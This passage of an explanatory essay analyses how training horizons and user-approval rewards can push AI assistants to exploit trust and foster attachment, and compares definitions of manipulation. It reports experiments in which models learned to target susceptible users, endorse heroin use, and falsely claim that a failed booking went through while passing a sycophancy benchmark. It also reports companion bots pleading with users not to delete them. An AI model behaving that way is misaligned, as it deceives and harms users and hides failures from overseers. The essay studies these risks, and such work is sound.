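| Inaction | Shows what the assistant caused, but not whether it was good | Same, and silence hurts once a bond exists |
| Actual reliability (calibrated trust) | Best standard for the level of trust, where success is measurable | No equivalent |
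| Cause of the trust (warranted trust) | Detects trust won by charm or fakery; people must be able to notice changes in performance | Applies only to beliefs behind the affection |
| Neutral version of the assistant | Isolates trust that comes from manner alone | Best way to measure what warmth does; someone must define neutral |
| Norms for the role | Indicate what the person should be able to rely on | Judge how the AI wins affection; some roles are bad ones |
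| The person's endorsement | Useful once they know the assistant's record | Useful before and after disclosure; affection can bias the later answer |
| Wellbeing and other relationships | Often too slow to reveal misplaced trust | Best guide to cost; misses contented deception |
| Reasons in the relationship | Largely covered by reliability and its role in causing trust | On Kolodny's view, shows whether affection is misplaced; on Frankfurt's, love needs no such reasons |

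## What training rewards: time horizons, trust and attachment

Training an AI to plan further ahead tends to protect its users' trust, because people who stop trusting it use it less. It can also encourage the AI to make people attached, because attached people come back. Neither effect is reliable. Short horizons don't prevent exploitation either. In one set of experiments, language models learned to exploit trusting people in conversations only one or two replies long. The calculations about Ines again use illustrative numbers.

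### Three effects of a longer horizon

Some researchers argued for keeping AI systems short-sighted so that they would have no incentive to influence people. Others found such incentives even with a one-step horizon, or suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

The training horizon limits what a system can learn to do. If it takes ten conversations to make someone attached, training on single conversations can't reinforce the behavior that causes the attachment, because each episode ends before the attachment forms. A longer horizon lets the system learn slower strategies as well as those it could already learn.

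A longer horizon also gives slow influence time to make up for the reward it loses at first. For example, under real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the best policy over three steps. Over two steps, it yields a reward of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon includes delayed losses in the total. In the clickbait example, a recommender with a one-step horizon shows clickbait, because users become disillusioned only later. With a longer horizon, it shows news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait.

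When these effects combine, the better policy can change more than once as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, influence loses 10 points at each of two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gains 1 point per step. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for all other horizons that allow it. In another example, influence is better for every odd horizon and no even one.

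### Lost trust and gained attachment

Suppose Ines consults the assistant once a week, and her trust in it is 0.8. A straight answer earns the developer points equal to her trust. An oversold answer earns 1.5 times her trust but halves that trust from the following week. Over one week, overselling earns 1.2 points and a straight answer earns 0.8. Over three weeks, overselling every time earns 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.1, while straight answers earn 2.4. The best plan is to give straight answers in the first two weeks and oversell in the third, which earns 2.8.

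The assistant oversells the last answer because there is no later week in which overselling could reduce its reward. Carroll and colleagues show that this problem disappears in the clickbait example if the system replans at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, because it then never reaches a last step. But some relationships have a foreseeable end, such as the final week of a cancelled subscription.

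Attachment can reverse the effect of the horizon. In the earlier example, Ines opened the app on 27% of evenings at the start and on 73% once she missed it, although she had come to enjoy it less. Suppose it takes 30 days of needy messages to make her miss the app, and they put her off at first, so she opens it on only 15% of evenings during that time. A system rewarded for visits loses 3.6 visits over the 30 days and then gains 0.46 per evening, so it is ahead after eight more evenings. The plan therefore lowers the system's total reward over a 30-day horizon but raises it over a 60-day horizon.

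The two kinds of harm to Ines affect the reward differently. When she loses trust, she uses the assistant less, so the developer loses something too. But when she is attached and no longer enjoys the chats, her distress without them brings her back. Extending the horizon to ten years would not help, because her visits never fall. Carroll and colleagues illustrate a similar trade-off with a hypothetical recommender. Its designers lengthen its horizon to stop clickbait, and it then learns to make users addicted. They say it is still an open question whether real recommenders have found such strategies.

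A long horizon protects trust only if people discover bad conduct within that horizon. If Ines took ten weeks to learn that an answer was oversold, a system with a horizon of ten weeks or less would oversell every time. A mistake in a loan can take years to discover. If Jones is right that trusting people explain away bad evidence, the delay may be longest for those who trust most. Several daily users in Beacock and colleagues' study also kept using assistants they considered unreliable, and a developer loses little by disappointing such users. Like the bonus that rewarded robots for gaining trust, a long horizon rewards hiding mistakes as well as avoiding them.

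Cultivating attachment can also fail to increase reward. Needy messages may drive people away before they become attached. The appeal may also fade, as it did over the month of the steering-vector trial. A longer horizon then discourages the strategy if the developer rewards enjoyment, but if the developer rewards visits, the reward may never reflect the fading enjoyment.

### When influence always pays in the end

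Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence. Their theorem covers a person with two possible reward functions, an original one (θ₀ here) and a changed one (θ₁), in a deterministic environment with finitely many states. The person's reward function changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent.

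Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the very long run, starting from state s and reward function θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s₁ the state just after the influence action, and Π₀ the set of policies that never change the person. The theorem applies if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all π₀ in Π₀ and ε is a positive number. For every sufficiently long horizon, any policy that maximizes real-time reward then influences the person.

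If the changed person can yield even slightly more reward per step than the unchanged person ever could, the system will eventually make up any one-off loss from changing them. Suppose plain help earns 1 point per message while Ines is unattached. The first bid for affection loses 2 points but leaves her permanently attached, so every later bid earns 1.1. The total from bidding overtakes the total from plain help at the 32nd message.

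Real attachments rarely meet the condition that the change is irreversible, since people get over them. But the condition may matter less than it appears to, because attachment fades when contact stops, and a system rewarded for attachment has no incentive to stop. Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system leaves him alone, yet long horizons still favour showing him conspiracies. The proof relies on the higher long-run average, so the same reasoning should work for a reversible change if that average includes the reward lost in keeping the person changed. If every third message to Ines had to be a grand gesture that lost 1 point, and the other two gained 1.5 each, the average would be 0.67, and plain help would score higher at any horizon.

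The requirement that the gain lasts is harder to meet for attachment. If Ines became attached and eventually scored every message below 1, the theorem would not apply, though bidding could still increase total reward over some middle range of horizons.

The theorem also covers good influence. If an assistant permanently wins Ines's trust by catching a false mileage figure, and is more useful to her from then on, it meets the same conditions.

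### What models learned from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round the model held conversations, and other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process with the updated model. They used four settings:

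| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit the user wanted to indulge | Encourage drug use, violence and theft |
| Booking | Hiding that the booking tool had failed, which users couldn't see | Claim the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Getting an undecided user to do something harmful that then felt good | Leave out the risks |
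| Politics | Agreement with the user | Endorse extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. One trained model told a chef who had survived an overdose that taking a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea.

Most people would not reward that kind of reply, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2% of the users susceptible. The model, which could read a short profile of each user, learned to encourage harm among the susceptible 2% and behave properly with everyone else. They then gave it two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. The model offered to help the "independent" Mateo explore the causes of his anger. It told the "gullible" one that his family and staff were weak and that he should show them who was boss.

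In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, models could also learn to identify those users by subtle differences in their opening messages or by how they answered the model's first reply, though this was sometimes a little harder.

One susceptible user's profile described a man who tended to follow suggestions from perceived authorities without question. This is close to what Mayer and colleagues call a propensity to trust, so in effect the training taught the model to find trusting people and treat them worse. The customer-service agents in the earlier deception study lied to trusting and wary customers about equally often. Williams and colleagues' model probably differed because it earned better ratings by treating the two groups differently.

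The experiments do not show a model building trust or attachment. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming", which exploits flaws in how people rate replies. They distinguish it from changing the people themselves in a deeper and more lasting way. They tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful than those trained with one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

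The users were simulated, and the researchers chose what these users would reward. The 2% result makes this less of a problem, because only a small minority of real users would have to rate replies the same way. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) that found similar effects with real people when the stakes were lower.

The safeguards had mixed results:

- *Adding safety data.* Harm in the therapy setting hardly fell even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.
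- *Filtering.* A second language model removed conversations it judged harmful before the main model trained on them. This often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, and the model instead learned to put users off. It warned someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring.
- *Standard tests.* On one sycophancy benchmark, the original model scored 0.14 and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored 0.13. A therapy model trained with added safety data scored 0.06, so it looked safer than the original although it was still harmful.

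The last result matters for any plan to protect trusting users by testing a model on average users. Researchers are still working on how to detect such targeting. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), for example, is about measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at people's vulnerabilities.

### Social reward hacking

Kirk and colleagues warn of social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to win short-term reward at the expense of a person's long-term well-being. The idea combines reward hacking with social engineering. In AI safety, reward hacking means raising a score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Social engineering is a fraudster's practice of winning someone's confidence to get at their money or information.

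Kirk and colleagues give the example of Replika chatbots that urged users not to delete the app. They connect this with *corrigibility*, the principle that people should be able to change an AI or shut it down without resistance. Users who are attached to an AI can resist such changes themselves, without any urging from it. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because an unintended effect of a long relationship is harder to identify than an attack.

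The therapy model's flattery of the gullible Mateo fits the definition well. The false booking fits less well, because the same lie would please a user just as much if it came from a machine with no social manner. A developer who looked only for misuse of social cues could miss the false booking.

The term "short-term" also causes difficulty, because Ines's well-being and the developer's reward can diverge over any period. An attachment that brings her back for ten years earns the developer long-term reward but could still be bad for her. Kirk and colleagues ask separately whether an AI should satisfy people now or challenge them for their later benefit, perhaps by making help a little harder to get so that they keep their skills. A longer horizon would favour an AI that challenges people only if the benefit eventually raised whatever the developer measures.

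### Shorter horizons and fixed baselines

Shortening the horizon weakens the incentive to cultivate attachment slowly, but it also removes the incentive to protect trust. It does not discourage flattery that is rewarded immediately.

A developer may also be training for a longer horizon than they realize. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Although the system picked one video at a time, its prediction covered everything the user would watch afterwards, which depended on the system's later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, the system will approach the best long-horizon policy, as long as its predictions are accurate and conditions stay stable. The same would apply to a companion app that scored each reply by the chance that the user would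 return within a month. Repeated retraining is common for language models too, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025).

Another remedy, constrained real-time reward, forbids any departure from the baseline. In the clickbait example, this rule leads the recommender to show news, but only because Carroll and colleagues count showing news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Users' trust survives under that default, so the rule protects it. But a new assistant starts with no trust and could never earn any if the baseline were silence. If the baseline were plain, honest help, the assistant could earn as much trust and affection as such help earns and no more, which seems reasonable. However, someone would have to predict how each person's feelings would develop under plain help, and the rule would forbid any deviation, even when a better explanation would earn more trust.

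### Removing the reward for acting through a state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more selective remedy. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. Instead of penalizing changes to a delicate state, they stop the AI from gaining by them. The AI chooses the action a that maximizes

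E[U(a, π, Z_ā)]

where U is total reward, π is the policy it expects to follow later, and Z_ā is the course the delicate state Z would take if the AI took a default action ā instead. Its actions can still change the real Z, but the objective ignores any reward that results.

In their example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary reward-maximizer pushes the person into the river. If the objective treats the person as still standing on the path, pushing gains the robot nothing, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way.

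Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty (how often they came back), assuming that it is fine to build loyalty through good service. The method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as fast as before. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method makes an AI safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do harm.

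For affection, the method removes the incentive in the earlier example. If the objective holds Ines at "unattached", plain help scores higher than bids, as it did under initial reward. Two problems remain:

- Kind questions about her father still beat plain help by her unattached scores. They make her attached as a side effect, so her affection is not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.
- Once she is attached, she prefers bids to plain help. The assistant then makes bids and keeps her attached, much as the robot takes the short way once the person is in the river.

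The drawback is greater for trust, because removing the reward for manipulating trust also removes the reason to protect it. In the weekly answers example, if the objective holds Ines's trust at 0.8, an oversold answer counts as 1.2 every week and a straight one as 0.8, so the assistant always oversells. Its expected total over three weeks is 3.6 points, but her trust actually falls to 0.4 and then 0.2, so it earns only 2.1.

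Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by leaving loyalty out of the delicate state. If a developer also leaves trust out, the assistant has a reason to keep the user's trust, but it also gains from raising that trust through flattery or a faked review.

A developer could try a compromise, because the method cuts individual arrows in a diagram of causes and effects. The developer could keep the arrow from the assistant's actual results to Ines's trust, and cut the arrows from its manner and its claims about itself. Suppose catching the false mileage raises her trust by 0.1, a compliment raises it by another 0.1, and each unit of trust is worth 1 point a week for ten weeks. The assistant would get credit for 1 point instead of 2. Overselling would count against it again, as long as Ines found out that the results were disappointing.

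Farquhar and colleagues do not test a split like this, and it would be hard to carry out. The developer would have to work out how much of Ines's trust came from each source. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single step, so the developer would need a simulation or further assumptions. The developer would also have to record what happened rather than what users believed. Otherwise, a false report of a successful booking would count as a good result.

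It is less clear which arrow to keep for affection, because there is no agreed way for an assistant to deserve it. A developer could cut all the arrows and add a rule for people who are already attached, such as scoring every reply as an unattached person would. The assistant would then give Ines plain help, even though such help now feels cold to her.

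## Which definitions of manipulation survive

No published definition of manipulation works for both trust and affection. Definitions based on what an AI gains count trustworthy assistants as manipulative, while definitions that require secrecy exclude an AI companion that openly begs its user to stay. For trust, the most useful question is whether the AI misled the person's reasoning. Affection seldom depends on reasoning, so a definition also has to cover emotional pressure.

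Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort earlier definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Two other ideas are common. One counts any departure from how a person would naturally have developed, and the other counts influence that bypasses or subverts reasoning. Four cases can test all six:

- *The accurate assistant* wins Ines's trust by getting loan sums right.
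- *The confident assistant* wins it by sounding sure, whether or not it is right.
- *The pleading companion* tells its user that it needs him and begs him not to log off.
- *The chosen companion* is as warm as its user asked. She read what the warmest setting does and picked it, and a year later she can't get to sleep without talking to it.

Most people would accept the accurate assistant and object to the confident assistant and the pleading companion. They would probably disagree with each other about the chosen companion. Nobody seems to have written a formal definition of manipulation specifically for trust or affection, so the verdicts below come from general definitions. The numbers about Ines are illustrative.

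### Incentive

An AI has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. Researchers make this precise with a *causal influence diagram*, which has nodes for the AI's decision, for its reward, and for the parts of the world that matter in between. Arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. An AI has one over a variable X, such as Ines's trust, if some action d satisfies

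E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy. U is the AI's total reward when it acts optimally. U_{X_d} is the reward it would get if X took the value that action d would have given it, while the AI's own action stayed the same.

Suppose the assistant's reward equals Ines's trust, which is 0.8 if the assistant checks its sums and 0.6 if it doesn't. An assistant that checks its sums then has an incentive to control her trust. If a confident tone brings her trust to 0.8 and a plain one leaves it at 0.6, an assistant that sounds confident has the same incentive.

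Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. Any assistant that gets more reward when people rely on it has such a path through trust, and any companion that gets more reward when people return has one through affection. The definition is therefore far too broad. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, but knowing the strength would not have helped here because both assistants gain 0.2.

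The definition also misses some cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human-written text. If a charity ran a companion that earned nothing from longer conversations, the companion might still plead with users because it had learned from novels in which lovers plead.

The best argument for focusing on incentives is that developers can look for them before anyone has used the product, although finding one does not establish manipulation. Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. Developers can also use the diagram to find remedies. For example, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so the recommender gains nothing by changing those opinions. For trust,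 however, this has the same drawback as Farquhar and colleagues' method, because the assistant would lose its reason to keep Ines's trust.

### Intent

An AI may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, or it may do something manipulative by chance while trying out actions in training. Carroll and colleagues add intent as a criterion to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind.

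Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention formally. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car as well. He would leave the garage alone if the money were guaranteed, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn it down if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

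This test can separate trust that an assistant seeks from trust that comes as a side effect. Suppose that an unchecked loan sum is wrong, that skipping the check saves the assistant 0.1 points, and that Ines's trust depends on whether the sum turns out right. Here are two assistants with different rewards:

| What the assistant does | Rewarded for correct sums and trust | Rewarded for trust alone |
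|---|---|---|
| Checks the sum | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Skips the check | 0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Skips the check, with trust guaranteed at 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |

Both assistants check the sum, and both have an instrumental control incentive over her trust. But only the second is accurate in order to be trusted. If her trust were guaranteed, it would stop checking, while the first would continue because 0.9 is less than 1.8.

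Even so, the second assistant has not manipulated Ines. Many accountants do careful work mainly to keep their clients, and that isn't manipulation. But the test does show that this assistant would fake the review instead if that were an easier way to win her trust, which a developer would want to know.

The test can miss the confident assistant. Carroll and colleagues mention that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because authoritative answers fooled human raters during training. A model with that habit would sound just as sure if Ines's trust were guaranteed, so the test would find no intent. In a similar case from a video game, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end kept running to the end when researchers put the coin right in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not intended to get the coin.

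The definition based on intent handles the companions better. If the pleading companion stops pleading once its user promises to stay, its aim was to keep him there. The chosen companion's warmth comes from a setting, so that warmth would presumably stay the same however attached its user became. By this definition, the companion did not intend her dependence, but the damage may still be real, as with the neighbour's car.

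Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. The model told a user with a possible heart attack to call an ambulance instead of treating himself, but recommended aspirin once the prompt said that an ambulance was coming. By their test, it had intended to get him emergency help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but it probably refused because the added sentence sounded suspicious. An assistant told "I'll trust you whatever you say" might also become more careful because the remark is worrying, and the test would then wrongly imply that it had intended to gain the user's trust.

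A looser standard would help with the confident assistant. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator needs only to have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. By that standard, a company would be manipulating people if it wanted them to rely on its assistant, knew that the assistant's confident tone inflated their trust, and didn't change it, even if the model itself passed the test.

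### Covertness

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change them, and they think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, when a person knows about the influence, the AI is persuading them if they meaningfully assent to it and coercing them if they don't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation similarly, as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

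This definition fits the confident assistant well. Ines knows that she trusts it, but she probably doesn't realize that its tone is the reason. The definition also doesn't count the accurate assistant as manipulative, if she only needs to know that her trust rose because the sums were right. If she had to understand how the system works, almost every AI would count as covert, because even its designers don't fully understand it. Researchers can't simply ask people whether an AI changed them, since the question may prompt them to say yes.

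Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that people can recognize a guilt trip and still be manipulated by it. The pleading companion is an example. Many of the people who stayed with the companion Jessie repeated that they wanted to leave, so they clearly knew it was trying to keep them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* compares such messages with an older trick called *confirmshaming*. Confirmshaming works only if the user reads the message, because it relies on emotional language in a dialog box to suggest that the user's choice is a disappointment.

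On Carroll and colleagues' account, pleading with someone who is aware of it and doesn't assent would have to be coercion. But they also describe coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option. The user can close the app and feel bad about it, which is unpleasant but still acceptable, so the plea doesn't fit any of their categories.

Those who define manipulation as covert influence can reply that the motive has to be hidden, not the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a view of this kind. The companion's plea suggests that it will suffer, but it may be pleading because its developer rewarded long sessions. The revised definition would therefore cover much commercial pleading. Yet if the app displayed that explanation beside every plea, the definition would no longer count the pleas as manipulation, even though a lonely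 man might still feel too guilty to leave.

Whether the chosen companion counts as manipulative depends on what its user had to know. Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers people who are unaware of an attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and values. The user knew the companion was warm, but she may not have foreseen that she would come to depend on it, so the last part of this definition could cover her.

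Disclosure may not have protected her anyway. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that people can form close and harmful relationships with chatbots they know are AI, and cites evidence that labelling a system as AI can increase people's trust in it.

### Harm and departures from a baseline

Carroll and colleagues take their formal definition of harm from Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it. This requires a baseline for what would have happened otherwise, so the difficulties of choosing one for a relationship apply here too. For example, the chosen companion has harmed its user if she would otherwise have learned to sleep on her own, but it is helping her if the alternative is switching it off tonight.

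Defining manipulation by harm can also misclassify cases where the baseline is clear. Suppose the confident assistant happens to get loan sums right 95% of the time, and its tone raises Ines's estimate from 72.5% to 86%. She stops checking sums for small loans and gains 0.75 points per sum, although the tone would have raised her estimate just as much if half the sums had been wrong. In the earlier example, the true warning about the mileage left her 1 point per sum worse off. A definition based on harm would therefore count the honest warning as manipulation, but not the bluff.

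Carroll and colleagues accept that manipulation need not be harmful. Their example is the organ donor form, where changing the default greatly increases registrations, largely because few people bother to opt out. The pleading companion raises the opposite problem, since a single plea may take only a minute or two of someone's evening. If that is too little to count as harm, then under a definition that requires harm from each message, none of the pleas is manipulation.

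Harm is still a good basis for setting priorities. A developer who finds several manipulative habits in a model should start with those that do the most harm.

Some researchers treat all intentional influence as manipulative so that they don't have to judge harm. A broader version counts any departure from a person's natural evolution, which is how the 2024 DR-MDP paper defines influence, though not manipulation. Under this version, all four cases count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that software that picks maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. People can also ask to be influenced. For example, someone may want a recommender to get them to learn more maths.

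The broad definition has the advantage that designers need not agree on which changes are good. But they still have to say what the natural course would have been, and Carroll and colleagues worry that people might have become more polarized without the recommender. Designers therefore have to choose a baseline for trust and affection, as they do for harm.

An assistant can't avoid influencing people, since every reply has some tone, but a particular influence can still be objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door on the way to a job interview.

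### Bypassing or subverting reasoning

The strictest form of this account defines manipulation as changing behaviour without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly anything meets that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including charm, guilt trips and nagging, and concludes that none of them bypasses reason completely.

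*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation more loosely, as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if the person finds them sound on scrutiny.

The looser version fits trust well. The accurate assistant passes, because Ines can check its sums and would still trust it afterwards. The confident assistant fails, although it works more by giving her bad evidence than by bypassing her reasoning. Suppose she thinks a careful assistant would sound sure 80% of the time and a glib one only 20%. If she considers the two equally likely at first, a confident answer should raise her estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 72.5% to 86%, just as the mileage catch did. But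 if both kinds always sound sure, the tone is no evidence of accuracy, and her estimate should stay at 72.5%. The extra 13.5 points of trust are then unsupported. She reasoned correctly, but from the false assumption that sounding sure is a sign of care. That assumption is reasonable about a mechanic who would be embarrassed to be wrong.

The account is much harder to apply to affection. Nobody argued Ines into being fond of the assistant. If a feeling that doesn't come from reasons counts as bypassing reason, then shared jokes and a kind voice are manipulative, and so is nearly every friendship. If manipulation has to interfere with reasoning already under way, most affection falls outside the definition, including affection that a company cultivates for profit. A company can do this without making an argument or even a false statement. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes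 how companion apps give the AI a persona and build up a private history with the user until the AI seems irreplaceable.

The account still applies to some of these cases. A companion that claimed to have lain awake worrying about Ines's father would give her a false reason to care about the companion. Affection also influences decisions that people do reason about, such as whether to log off or pay for another month. When the pleading companion says that it needs its user, it offers him a reason to stay. If the companion can't suffer, that reason is false and his guilt is unfounded. But he might have a real reason to consider staying if it can, so judging the plea requires a view about the companion's inner life.

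### Combining the parts

Franklin and colleagues quote a combined definition from the 2023 paper, under which an AI is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone "intentionally and covertly". Requiring incentive, intent and covertness together excludes many innocent cases, but it also excludes any manipulation that doesn't meet one of them. The pleading companion isn't covert, and a habitually confident assistant may have no intent. The definition could even include an accurate assistant, if it checked its sums only to win Ines's trust and she didn't know that was its reason.

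*CogManip* (2026), which tests language models for manipulation over several turns of conversation, defines manipulation as strategic, covert interference with rational deliberation. Its list of tactics includes winning trust by excessive catering, which fits that definition. It also includes inducing dependence through coercion, which fits less well because people usually notice coercion.

A better approach for these cases is to offer alternatives. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts an AI's message as manipulative if the person's response benefits the AI and at least one of these conditions holds:

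- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person has adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person is under pressure, because the AI will impose a cost if they don't do as it says.

It does not require intent. The paper includes pressure because accounts of manipulation as trickery leave out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

The accurate assistant benefits from Ines's trust but meets none of the three conditions. The confident assistant gives her a faulty belief. The pleading companion applies pressure, as long as guilt counts as a penalty. The chosen companion also meets none of the conditions, unless its user's dependence is itself a faulty mental state. No other definition here handles the four cases as well.

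The definition's main weakness is the word "faulty". A developer can check trust against the assistant's record or the person's evidence, but in the case of affection, only the beliefs behind it can be faulty in this sense. The definition is also broad, and Carroll and colleagues report that those who proposed it acknowledge it might include a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions. Because the definition requires the AI to benefit, it would not cover the charity's companion that pleads without gaining anything, so a developer concerned with users might drop that requirement.

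Under this definition, a person can come to depend on an honest and undemanding companion without being manipulated. That seems right. The woman who chose the warmest setting may need help, and the companion's developer may have a duty to provide it, even if the companion did not manipulate her.

### Feelings that change when donations do not

A company or regulator that skips these distinctions and looks only at what people do can miss a lot, as an experiment in *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the experiment, 360 people in the EU and the UK chatted for three minutes with a GPT-4o agent that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The agent had one of eight personalities, each combining optimism or pessimism, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then chose how much of a virtual €10 to donate,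 and afterwards rated the agent and their own feelings.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Donations | No significant difference among the eight personalities (p = 0.07) |
| General trust in the agent | No significant difference among the eight (p = 0.06) |
| Perceived competence | 0.37 points lower for pessimistic agents, 0.36 higher for rational ones |
| How pleasant people felt | 1.85 points lower after a pessimistic agent |
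| How much in control people felt | 1.17 points lower after a pessimistic agent |

The pessimistic agents left people feeling worse and less in control. They also seemed less competent, but they did not raise significantly less in donations. Someone who looked only at donations would have concluded that the agent's personality made no clear difference.

The experiment does not rule out an effect of personality on giving. It was large enough to detect medium effects but could easily have missed small ones. Pessimistic agents raised slightly more than optimistic ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The money was also virtual.

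People who felt closer to the agent gave more, by about €1 for each point of closeness. Genç and colleagues treat such perceptions as an indirect way an agent could influence decisions. But participants rated the agent after deciding what to give, so some may have adjusted their opinion of it to match what they gave.

Judging these agents by their results has another problem. The researchers instructed all eight to make up realistic data and stories, so every version was manipulative by any definition that covers false information. The comparison could not reveal this because it included no honest version.

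In nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. More frequent cues did not consistently predict more change. The measure also counts changes that came from good arguments, so a large change is not in itself evidence of manipulation. To test for manipulated trust, a developer would have to record what the assistant said and what the person came to believe about the assistant, even if the person's choices stayed the same.

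### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law does require an effect on behaviour. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

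The confident assistant could break this rule if its tone led Ines to accept a ruinous loan, but not if she only came to trust it too much. Even with the loan, the developer might have a defence if the model picked up the tone by accident in training. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines suggest that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. The pleading companion is a clearer case of purposeful manipulation. Its openness need not excuse it, because the rule lists manipulative techniques separately from subliminal ones. But a few extra minutes of conversation would hardly count as significant harm.

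Franklin and colleagues argue that a rule about behaviour leaves a gap, because an AI can change people's preferences now and their behaviour much later. They were discussing a 2023 draft of the Act, but the final text still refers to behaviour. The same gap exists for trust. An assistant might inflate Ines's trust in March and recommend a bad loan in November, in a message that contains nothing manipulative. Krook accepts that the Act covers cumulative harm, but doubts that it will prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant conversations.

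Adding preferences to the rule, as Franklin and colleagues propose, would not cover trust or affection unless the law defined preferences very broadly. If trust and affection were added too, the rule would also cover an assistant that gains trust by being accurate, unless the rule said which ways of changing trust and affection are wrong.

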